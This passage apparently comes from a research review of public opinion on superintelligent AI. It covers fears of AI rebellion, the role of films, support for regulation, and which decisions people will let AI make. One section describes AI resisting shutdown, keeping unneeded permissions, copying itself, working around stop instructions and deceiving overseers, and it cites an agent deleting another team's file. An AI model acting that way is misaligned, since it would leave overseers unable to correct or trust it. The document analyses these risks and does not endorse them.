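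An experiment could show better than any of these surveys which beliefs lead people to expect a rebellion. Researchers could describe the same superintelligence to all participants, but tell some that it has feelings and others that it has none, and independently vary whether it chooses its own goals or its developers assign them. If people expected even an unfeeling system with assigned goals to treat humans badly, their fear would not require a belief that the AI is conscious or has a will of its own.

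### How people explain their fears

Surveys with fixed answers suggest the idea of a hostile superintelligence to respondents. Open questions reveal more of what people think about unprompted, and the answers often concern human misconduct and faulty machines.

In 2026, YouGov published interviews in which UK residents discussed AI with an automated interviewer. About 32 per cent raised misuse and online harms, such as fraud, deepfakes and abusive content, and 26 per cent raised ethics, fairness and social impact. Misuse was among the most emotionally charged topics. One man over 55 from the North West of England described how sophisticated the manipulation of news and social media had become and predicted that "it will all end in chaos." He appears to have expected people, rather than AI itself, to cause that chaos.

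Americans surveyed in August 2025 gave more mundane reasons for distrusting AI. Civiqs (2025) found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe and half did not trust it to be helpful. When respondents explained in their own words why AI was unsafe, their main reason was that it produces inaccurate information. An AI that is unsafe in this sense might give the wrong dose of a medicine or invent a legal case. A smarter AI should make fewer of these errors, which may be one reason people who call current AI unsafe can still trust a more intelligent version more.

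These answers are compatible with the polls about superintelligence, because people asked about AI usually think of the AI they know, such as chatbots, which make mistakes every day but have not turned against humans. The answers do suggest that many people will say they expect a superintelligence to rebel when a pollster asks about one, but think first of other dangers when they talk about AI in general. Interviewers could ask people who predict poor treatment what the machine would want and why. Some would probably describe hatred, while others might say that it would treat humans as humans treat ants when they build a road.

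### The influence of films

YouGov suggested that decades of *Terminator* and *Matrix* films might have influenced the answers to its 2023 question. This is plausible, since the films show machines at war with humanity, but YouGov offered no evidence for it.

Pauketat and colleagues' 2023 survey of Americans offers some evidence that films are not the main source of the fear. People who agreed more strongly that reality matches science fiction perceived slightly more risk from AI, but this belief was more strongly related to trusting AI and feeling positive about it. People who identified more closely as science fiction fans also trusted AI more and were more concerned about how it is treated. Perhaps they remember the helpful robots as well as the murderous ones, or perhaps people who already like technology choose to watch films about it.

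The 2024 AIMS data suggest the same. Participants from Prolific read and watched more about AI and robots than those in the census-matched sample, and they perceived less threat. Pauketat and colleagues calculated that the difference in exposure accounted for about 39 per cent of the gap in perceived threat, so greater exposure must have gone with less fear. This is only a rough test of the influence of films, because the question also covered news, product descriptions and academic papers.

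People apparently don't expect something just because they have often seen it on a screen. Films have shown zombies and alien invaders for decades, yet in YouGov's 2025 poll only 3 per cent of Americans chose a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 2 per cent chose an alien invasion. Sixteen per cent chose robots and AI. Unlike zombies, AI exists and is improving quickly, and prominent scientists and executives are warning about it.

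Recent changes in opinion are also hard to attribute to films. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it was 45 per cent in 2023 and 44 per cent in 2026. Both groups grew up with much the same films, so politics and news coverage are likelier explanations. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of public warnings about AI's risks, and Quinnipiac's poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents.

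Still, comparisons between heavy and light viewers could miss an effect that films have on everyone. Almost any adult in Britain or the United States knows roughly what the Terminator is, even without having seen the film. If that shared image makes everyone more fearful, fans will be no more afraid than other people. Surveys in places where these films are little known would provide a better comparison. Yogeeswaran and colleagues found that short, documentary-style films about robots can change attitudes for a while.

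Films may influence how people imagine an AI disaster more than how much they fear one. Someone frightened by a scientist's warning about AI might picture an army of resentful robots because they have seen one in films. To test this, researchers could show one group a film about a machine revolt, another a film about a friendly robot, and a third an unrelated film. Some weeks later, they could ask everyone how likely an AI disaster is and how it would start. If the films affected only the answers about how it would start, they would explain why people imagine a rebellion but not why they fear AI.

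### Different signs of danger

In the expert argument from instrumental convergence, an AI also ends up resisting human control, but it doesn't have to be conscious, resent anyone or choose its own goal. A system that faithfully pursued a goal set by its developers could still have reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources. People who feel safe because AI "only does what it is programmed to do" have therefore ruled out the kind of rebellion shown in films, but they haven't addressed the expert argument.

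The two accounts suggest looking for different warning signs. A person who expects a revolt would watch for hostility, such as a chatbot that insults its users, complains about servitude or says it wants to be free. Someone persuaded by instrumental convergence would focus more on how a system uses its access to computers, money and other resources. They would check whether it keeps permissions it no longer needs, copies itself to another machine or works around an instruction to stop, even if its tone is polite. An AI that refused to shut down would alarm both.

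Watching AI systems for hostility can produce false alarms. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about unhappy robots, so a model can generate a moving complaint about its captivity without any plan to escape. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that a language model had developed subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues note that some critics dismissed the claim as premature and others called it a distraction from more pressing risks.

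False reassurance is probably the more serious problem. In Pauketat and colleagues' 2023 survey, people who thought language models were friendly with humans also tended to think the models maintained human-safe goals. But developers train chatbots to be friendly, and a friendly manner is weak evidence of what an agent will do when a shortcut is available. The agent that deleted another team's file in Faisal's example showed no sign of hostility.

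Deception is an especially important warning sign for people who accept the expert argument, because a system with a reason to avoid shutdown may also have a reason to hide what it is doing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that many Americans recognised that AI cannot experience genuine emotions, but just under half accurately assessed its ability to deceive humans. People who know that chatbots have no feelings, and believe that only a resentful machine would turn on humans, have little reason to check whether a chatbot is misleading them.

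The expert's signs can also mislead. An agent that keeps a permission or ignores a rule may have misunderstood its instructions, as some of the models that AISI tested may have done. Or, as Thorstad's objection suggests, an AI might take a little extra power when it is useful without seeking enough to disempower humanity. A single incident is therefore weak evidence of the danger Bostrom describes. A system that resisted shutdown or gathered resources across many tasks with unrelated goals would be more worrying, because instrumental convergence predicts that pattern and an isolated misunderstanding would not explain it.

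## How these expectations relate to support for AI regulation

Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated, and large majorities fear what it may do. No published study seems to have directly tested whether people want regulation because they expect a rebellion, and none seems to have linked the benevolence expectation to views on policy. Myers and Everett asked only about trust and danger. The nearest evidence comes from an American survey that covered attitudes toward both AI and its regulation, a series of polls from 2026, and a few experiments on how films and news affect opinion.

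### What a direct test would need

Testing the link directly would require asking the same people what they expect a smarter AI to be like and which policies they support. Separate polls cannot show how much these views overlap. If 60 per cent of one sample expect an AI rebellion and 60 per cent of another want stricter rules, the share of the population holding both views could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

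The researchers would also have to measure other reasons for wanting regulation. A warehouse worker who expects a machine to take her job may come to dislike AI in general. She might then tell a pollster that a superintelligence would be cruel and that the government should restrict AI, but both answers would stem from the expected loss of her job.

Controlling for perceived threat can hide the effect of expecting smarter AI to be kinder. Suppose people with this expectation feel less threatened, and want less regulation for that reason. A researcher who compared only people who felt equally threatened would find that the expectation made no difference, because it affects support for regulation by changing how threatened people feel. She would need to run the analysis both with and without perceived threat.

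An experiment would show more clearly than a survey whether these expectations affect support for regulation. Researchers could tell one group that tests had found smarter AI systems to be more considerate, and tell another group that tests had found no difference. They would check that the two groups now expected different things of a smarter AI, then ask both whether they supported the same AI regulation bill.

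### Evidence from the AIMS survey

The closest study is the 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, in which Pauketat and colleagues also asked about policy. They averaged related answers into indices, which formed two clusters. The risk cluster contains perceived existential risk, perceived threat and caution about AI development. The morality cluster contains trust in AI, positive emotions towards it, concern about how people treat it, and the belief that language models have minds. People who scored high on the risk cluster tended to score low on the morality cluster.

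The morality cluster is mostly about whether people owe moral consideration to AI, for instance whether torturing a robot is wrong. Its name could also suggest that it is about whether a robot would behave morally towards people, but it covers little of that.

The caution index averages support for global bans on developing sentience in AI, on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids. People who felt more threatened by AI tended to support these bans more, as one would expect if fear increases demand for regulation. But a ban on cyborgs is very different from safety rules for chatbots. The Sentience Institute suggests that support for bans on combining humans with machines may partly reflect a fear of contamination. The risk index also measures more than fear, because one of its three statements, that AI safety is among the most important issues in the world, is close to a political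 opinion.

The index on minds is the relevant one for the benevolence expectation, and it mixes reasoning and friendliness with feelings and the pursuit of power. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who credited language models with more of these capacities gave less support to the three bans. This pattern would appear if people who think AI is both clever and good see less need to restrict it.

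This is the closest existing evidence, but it is not very close. A high score on such a mixed index does not always mean a good opinion of AI. The questions were also about the language models of 2023, while the benevolence expectation is about what happens when a machine gets smarter. Someone can find ChatGPT friendly and expect its successor to be no friendlier. Pauketat and colleagues add that the influence could be reversed, with fear making people less willing to attribute a mind to AI.

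They also ran regressions, which estimate how well several variables together predict another, but the predictors were demographic, such as age, gender and political orientation. They did not test whether perceived threat, mind or morality predicts support for regulation. Their published data would allow it, because the same respondents said whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development and whether they trusted the creators of language models to put safety before profits. A simple model would be:

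R = a + b₁S + b₂P + b₃D + b₄C

R is support for such regulation, S is the belief that language models maintain human-safe goals, P is the belief that they seek power, D is distrust of their creators, C is how conservative the person is, and a is a constant. If believing that models have safe goals reduces support for regulation, b₁, the coefficient on S, should be negative. If b₁ were negative without D in the model and close to zero with it, distrust of the creators would probably explain the link between S and R. Even a clearly negative b₁ would not show whether people's beliefs about AI's goals came before their views on regulation.

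### Polls on regulation and pace in 2026

Many polls asked Americans about AI policy in the autumn of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) presents a University of Southern California survey. Three others asked about regulation in different words: Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) and a Harvard poll of voters described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

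| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Millman | 2,980 US adults, October | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 76% too little |
| MediaPost | US voters, published 2 October | Should a bipartisan government agency regulate AI? | 74% in favour |
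| Navigator Research | Americans, published 21 October | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Rutgers University | Americans, August | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

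The questions in the table are paraphrases. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent thought it very important. CBS News reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Navigator found 66 per cent support, six points higher than in December 2025. But none of the questions in the table is about what a more intelligent AI would be like, so people with any of the lay theories, or none, could have given these answers.

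### Fear of AI agents and support for safety standards

Quinnipiac asked the same people about safety standards and about their fears, so the totals set limits on how far the answers overlap. Even if all of the 33 per cent who worried more about autonomous agents than about human misuse supported the standards, other people must make up the rest of the 86 per cent:

86 − 33 = 53

At least 53 per cent of Americans support the standards but do not name autonomous agents as their greater worry. They make up more than three-fifths of all supporters.

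These people may also fear a rebellion, since the question let them choose only one danger. Because 86 per cent support the standards and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, at least 59 per cent (86 + 73 − 100) must be in both groups.

In the sample, 25 per cent were not worried about humanity's survival, and only 14 per cent opposed independent standards for AI companies or gave no opinion. At least 11 per cent (25 − 14) must therefore have supported the standards without being worried, which is at least 44 per cent of the unworried group. This shows that people can want AI companies regulated without fearing that AI will end humanity.

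Fear of autonomous agents may still make people more supportive of regulation. The totals do not show whether support for standards was higher among people who named agents as the greater worry or among the 52 per cent who named human misuse. Support could be anywhere from 58 to 100 per cent in the first group and from 73 to 100 per cent in the second.

### Other reasons for wanting regulation

Distrust of AI companies is the most obvious alternative explanation for support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Someone who distrusts a company's leaders has a reason to want independent standards even if she expects a smarter AI to be kind, because she may doubt that the company would let it be.

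Millman calls distrust of large technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, but reports no comparison between people who trust the companies and people who don't. In that survey, 71 per cent of respondents did not trust these companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, which house the computers that run AI, and 76 per cent thought the government was doing too little about AI. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 54 per cent of respondents (0.71 × 0.76) would still hold both. Distrust predicts support for regulation only if the actual share who hold both is larger than that.

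Distrust cannot fully explain support for regulation either, since people who want the government to regulate AI often distrust the government too. In the same survey, 59 per cent did not trust the national government at all over data centres. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that Americans trusted governments less than any other part of the system that produces AI, including companies. Yet 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI down. This may explain why Navigator Research found that people most trust independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

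Many people also think AI companies have several aims at once. In May, CBS News (2026) asked Americans what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage. Seventy-eight per cent said replacing human workers, and the same share said more power for the companies, but 71 per cent said scientific and medical advances. At least 49 per cent must therefore think the companies want both power and these advances, so people can want the companies regulated without thinking all their aims are bad.

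Fear for jobs is about as common as fear of losing control of AI. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many thought the same about protecting the country's workers. At least roughly six in ten must therefore hold both views.

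Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose answers show how hard it is to separate these motives. He worried mainly about losing his job and could imagine driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. If he supports regulation, a pollster who asked him only about killer robots would attribute his support to the wrong fear. A schoolteacher in Utah, who uses AI to create assignments, wanted rules to protect children and privacy, a view she can hold without expecting AI to have aims of its own.

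Misuse is another reason to support regulation, and it best fits the view of AI as a tool. Independent standards for companies could address misuse, for example by requiring chatbots to refuse to help make weapons, but they could also address systems that act on their own. It is therefore hard to tell from people's support for these standards which danger they have in mind.

Using AI often seems to make less difference to support for regulation than one might expect. According to Millman, 73 per cent of daily users thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, against 76 per cent of people who never use it. Support was highest, at 84 per cent, among people who use AI less than once a month. Rutgers University found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with about half of Americans in general. Daily users should differ much more from everyone else if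 using a capable, polite chatbot persuaded people that smart machines are good and this reduced their demand for regulation.

### Party cues

People also adopt political positions because politicians they support hold them, which political scientists call following a party cue. These cues have recently become clearer in AI policy. Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and President Trump has opposed one because he fears China would gain an advantage.

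YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. Labow reports that in late September 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought so, a gap of 22 points. The pollsters and the wording were different, so some of the increase in the gap may not be real. Still, one would expect the gap to widen if Republicans had begun to follow the president and Democrats to oppose him.

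A longer comparison supports the same conclusion. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans said in a Rutgers University survey that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Between the two surveys, Trump returned to the presidency and Democrats went from being the more confident party to the more worried one. Democrats' everyday theories about intelligence are unlikely to have changed so differently from Republicans' in two years unless politics changed them.

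Party affiliation explains differences in support for AI regulation much better than it explains why support is so high overall. In Millman, 68 per cent of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 86 per cent of Democrats. In Navigator's poll, 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation, compared with 56 per cent of independents. The Republican president opposes a slowdown, so something other than party loyalty must explain Republicans' support.

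### How the wording changes the answer

In the AIMS supplement, 71 per cent of people with an opinion agreed that they supported government regulation that slows down AI development. When the survey presented the opposite statement, that they opposed such regulation, 37 per cent agreed with that, as the Sentience Institute reports. The two figures add up to 108, so about 8 per cent must have agreed with both. (The sum is approximate, because slightly different people may have had an opinion on each statement.)

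The overlap could be much larger than 8 per cent. If some people disagreed with both statements, more people must have agreed with both to produce the same totals. At most 63 per cent (71 − 8) consistently supported the regulation, meaning they agreed with the first statement and rejected the second. If everyone who agreed with the second statement also agreed with the first, that share would be only 34 per cent (71 − 37). Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and others may have missed the single word that differs between the two statements. A majority may well have supported slower development, but the 71 per cent figure overstates how many had a settled view.

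Answers to questions about a pause depend even more on the options offered. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. A year later, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people may accept a pause when the alternative is to carry on as before, but prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. This explanation is more likely than a shift in opinion between the polls, because worry about AI was rising, which should have made a stop more popular.

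Adding information to a poll question can change support for some answers but not others. The Sentience Institute cites a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72 per cent of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. When the question was more detailed, the share who preferred slowing down was the same, but 15 per cent preferred speeding up. The extra detail apparently led some people without a preference to favour speeding up.

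Survey results also depend on whether people can choose "not sure" or a middle answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 16 per cent chose "not sure". Among those who gave a view, the share who thought it was too quick was 75 per cent. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on general attitudes to AI and found that many people take a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew survey, 37 per cent did, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so wording affects the size of the majority far more than its direction.

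Some survey questions use terms that respondents hardly know. The AIMS supplement asked when the first artificial general intelligence, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence would exist, without defining any of them. The median guesses were two, five and five years, which put general intelligence three years before human-level AI, although many specialists treat the two as roughly the same. In the same survey, 63 per cent supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. They may have sincerely wanted to ban something, but they probably did not all have the same thing in mind. Beliefs about how moral such a machine would be are probably no more settled. A person who invents answers about both morality and policy on the spot may make them fit together, which would create a correlation between lay theory and policy view that did not exist before the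 interview.

### Whether the benevolence expectation reduces support

With 86 per cent of Americans in favour of independent safety standards, there are only 14 per cent left who could be added. The benevolence expectation therefore cannot be reducing overall support for these standards by more than 14 points. But it could have a large effect on the people who hold it. If p is the share of people who hold the expectation, and e is how much it lowers a holder's chance of supporting the standards, then:

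p × e ≤ 0.14

If half of Americans expected smarter AI to be kind, that expectation could lower a person's chance of supporting safety standards by at most 28 percentage points. If only 15 per cent (the share of Britons who told YouGov that a superintelligence would treat people well) expected it, the effect could be as large as 93 points. The few opponents of safety standards could be largely people with this expectation or, just as easily, people who dislike any regulation, and the polls do not show which.

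High support for regulation among Americans in 2026 also counts against the simplest version of Myers and Everett's self-undermining prophecy, in which the public decides that a smarter AI needs no supervision. A milder version is still possible. People who expect AI to improve by itself might tell a pollster that they support safety standards, which takes no effort, but never contact a politician about regulation or change their vote over it. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy.

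The expectation could matter more where opinion is divided. Americans agree much less about how strict regulation should be, and even less about whether to stop AI development or slow it down. Someone who expects the next generation of AI to be kinder could support safety standards and still oppose a pause.

The polls also barely cover the narrow choice of how much to give up for regulation. Quinnipiac's question mentions that standards might slow AI development, but not by how much or what people would lose. A patient waiting for a new drug might accept a delay of three months and reject one of five years. If the benevolence expectation affects policy views, it may do so by changing how long a delay people will tolerate. Rutgers's question comes closer to testing this trade-off because it sets the risks against innovation, and it has the lowest support in the table.

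A comparison with China makes caution seem riskier. Fox News reported in December 2025 that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, which asked about pace without mentioning China, only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. The Fox question had no middle option, which would also have increased the share choosing speed.

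Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the December 2025 poll, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to do it, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. People who think smarter machines are better behaved might let the industry supervise itself, while people who expect machines to escape control might want governments to cooperate, since a system that escaped in one country could threaten others. But party may matter more than either belief. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Overall, 51 per cent favoured coordination and 49 per cent independence, but six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans did not.

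### Experiments that change beliefs about risk

Only an experiment can show that changing a belief about AI changes a policy view, and the best experiments so far are about robots. In the experiment by Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, telling people that robots could disobey increased both perceived threat and opposition to robotics research. This is a step towards showing that expecting rebellion affects policy views, because the ability to disobey is a large part of what people mean by rebellion. But opposing research is different from supporting regulation, since a person could want the government both to fund more research and to regulate the resulting robots.

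Research on news about AI has focused on people's worries. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

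A frightening headline adds a new worry to several that people already have, which makes it harder to argue that talk of a machine rebellion diverts the public from problems such as bias. Someone who already wants AI regulated because of fraud or lost jobs may become more afraid of extinction and still give the same answer about regulation. The main results concern people's worries, so they don't show how much support for regulation would rise as those worries grow.

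Pollsters sometimes include arguments in the question. Pauketat and colleagues repeated two YouGov questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One began with the statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The other began with the view of critics of a pause that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits. Randomly giving each person one version would make a simple persuasion experiment, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the prestige of the people making them. A respondent might support the pause because a thousand technology leaders did, without changing her mind about what AI is like.

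An experiment on the benevolence expectation would avoid that problem if both groups heard from the same experts. It would also need to ask about a policy on which people disagree. If 86 per cent of participants supported a measure at the start, making them more worried could raise support by at most 14 percentage points. A pause, a strict licensing rule or a long delay would leave room for support to rise or fall.

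## How these expectations affect where people will let AI decide

People can support AI regulation without any opinion about an AI's motives, because the rules bind the companies that make it. Such opinions should matter more once an AI makes decisions itself. Suppose a computer system chooses which of two patients gets a hospital's last intensive-care bed. Unlike a weather forecast, which can be checked the next day, no later event will show whether the choice was fair. The families probably can't follow the system's calculations, so they have to rely on what they think it was trying to do. A defendant is in much the same position when a judge has discretion over the sentence, and so is an asylum seeker whose case depends on whether an official believes her.

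People could accept the hospital's system for three reasons. They may think it is more moral than a doctor, because it cares more about patients or better understands what is fair. They may think it is less biased, because it has no personal ties to patients and nothing to gain. Or they may think only that it predicts more accurately which patient will survive. The benevolence expectation directly supports only the belief that the system is more moral. A person who sees AI as a tool can trust it to be unbiased because she thinks it has no motives.

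### Which uses people accept

Americans distinguish sharply between uses of AI. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 people in the United States how acceptable they found various ways of using or treating AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each person rated 12 of the 100 items, so about 70 people rated each item. For each item they rated, participants also ticked which of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability.

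| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Drafting new political policies | 2.62 | 69% | 29% | 40% | 44% | 65% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
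| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 56% | 27% | 25% | 52% |
| Triaging emergency patients | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% |

All these uses scored below 4, the neutral point, while using AI to discover drugs scored 4.89. Risk explains only part of the difference. The same share of participants called AI risky for emergency triage as for judging small claims, but triage scored more than a point higher. Fewer people thought using AI for triage was dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability, and more saw a benefit.

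Eriksson and colleagues predicted each item's acceptability from the five qualities, using an equation fitted to the other 99 items. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation between items. With only risk and benefit in the equation, the figure was 69.6 per cent. For the 40 uses by organisations, the fitted equation was:

A = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99C

A is acceptability, and the other letters are the shares of people who called a use risky (R), beneficial (B), dishonest (D), unnatural (U) or bad for accountability (C). For criminal sentencing, the equation subtracts 1.49 points for risk, 1.31 for unnaturalness, 0.89 for dishonesty and 0.61 for lost accountability, and adds 0.21 for benefit. This gives a predicted acceptability of 1.83, very close to the actual 1.85. Risk therefore accounts for only about a third of the points subtracted.

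The 91.4 per cent probably overstates how far these qualities determine acceptance. The same people rated both the qualities and the acceptability, so someone who already disliked AI judges might have rated them unfavourably on every quality. As a check, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the views of people who found an item acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, so that neither group's attitude could drive the result. The qualities then explained 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is still a lot.

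The five qualities can also describe the use of AI rather than its character. The 39 per cent who called AI sentencing dishonest may have thought that the machine would deceive the court, or that a court would be dishonest to present a calculation as justice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review, reports that Americans broadly accept AI that identifies criminal suspects but strongly oppose AI surveillance of crowds at protests and polling places. The technology may be similar in both cases, so the objection is probably to what the authorities would do with it, not to the AI's character.

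An international survey, *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring beliefs about the AI itself. It asked 10,000 people about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job required eight traits, including fairness, sincerity, competence and intelligence, and how far AI could have each trait at its full potential. People were more afraid of AI in a job when they thought it would fall short of the traits the job required.

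People in almost all the countries studied feared AI judges the most and AI journalists the least, according to heise online's *Significant differences in the fear of AI in professions*. Fear was higher in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States than in Japan, China and Turkey, according to a press release from the science news service idw.

If Dong and colleagues are right, making an AI more intelligent will do little to reduce fear of AI judges unless people also expect it to become fairer and more sincere. People who think intelligence brings benevolence expect these improvements, so they should be less afraid than others. But the study measured beliefs and fears at the same time, so fear of AI judges may also have lowered people's ratings of how fair AI could be.

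### Moral advice

People may think well of an AI's moral reasoning when they don't know an AI produced it, yet still be reluctant to ask one for moral advice. The evidence comes from the early days of chatbots. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4 the other. The researchers chose the best of 68 students' answers but used GPT-4's first attempt.

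Participants compared the passages and their unnamed authors on ten qualities, and could express no preference. On average, they chose GPT-4 in 2.96 more pairs than they chose the student for intelligence, 1.54 more for trustworthiness, and 1.17 more for virtue. They saw no difference in compassion. Only seven people guessed that an AI was involved.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Eighty per cent of participants were right more than half the time. Finally, participants answered questions about AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (2.62) and were reluctant to ask a chatbot for moral advice (2.38). They leaned towards strong regulation of the moral information that chatbots share (3.44).

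These answers are compatible with the blind ratings. GPT-4's lead in virtue was small, and it was compared with undergraduates, whom few people would consult about a serious moral problem. A reader can also admire an argument without wanting its author's guidance. But participants had read GPT-4's passages twice before answering, so unfamiliarity with its writing cannot fully explain their reluctance. Many of them apparently did not think that writing good moral arguments was enough to make an AI a suitable adviser.

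People who use chatbots more may feel differently. For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all aged 18 to 23, of whom 54 per cent had used chatbots for personal advice. Aharoni's participants were older Americans who rarely talked to chatbots, so the contrast between the studies doesn't prove that attitudes have changed since 2024.

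Liew and colleagues asked respondents to imagine consulting a chatbot about dilemmas such as a conflict between religious belief and a personal choice. With other impressions held constant, respondents who rated chatbots one standard deviation higher in intelligence rated them, on average, 0.20 standard deviations higher in morality. Perceived intelligence was not reliably linked to perceived agency, the capacity to act independently and on one's own intentions.

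This pattern would make sense if people thought of a smart chatbot as a good moral reference book. Liew and colleagues defined perceived morality as the capacity to tell right from wrong and make moral judgements, which is closer to moral competence than to caring about anyone. A halo effect could also explain the pattern, because likeability was linked to perceived morality about as strongly (0.21) as intelligence was. The survey doesn't show whether respondents would follow the chatbot's advice.

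### Judging skill and judging character

Employers assess skill when they set a typing test, and courts assess character when they decide whether a thief is sorry. People may believe that AI can judge some of these qualities but not others. Oliveira, Brands and colleagues (2024) studied this belief in *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, using research from the first half of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

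In three studies, 200 participants read short descriptions of the impression someone had made. Some descriptions concerned competence, such as solving a newspaper crossword, and others concerned morality, such as bribing a landlord. Participants rated how likely an AI was to have written each one. In the first and third studies, they thought AI was more likely to have written the descriptions about competence than those about morality. In the second study, which was by far the largest, this difference appeared only for favourable descriptions, so the results only partly supported the researchers' hypothesis.

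A direct question gave more consistent results. In the three studies, participants rated AI's ability to judge competence at 5.25, 4.97 and 4.68 on a 7-point scale, and its ability to judge morality at 4.25, 4.22 and 3.65. They had more doubts about AI as a judge of morality but did not dismiss it. The first and third studies had only 20 and 40 participants, mostly from the social circles of two students, so the exact figures may not hold for other people.

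In Eriksson's survey, AI hiring without human review scored 2.73, and AI judging small claims scored 2.64. Hiring should have scored much higher than judging if this belief determined which uses people accept. Applicants may think that hiring also involves judging character, or they may want someone to answer for a rejection. About two-thirds of participants thought that each use reduced accountability. Believing that an AI can assess a person correctly is evidently not enough for people to accept its decision.

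### Accuracy

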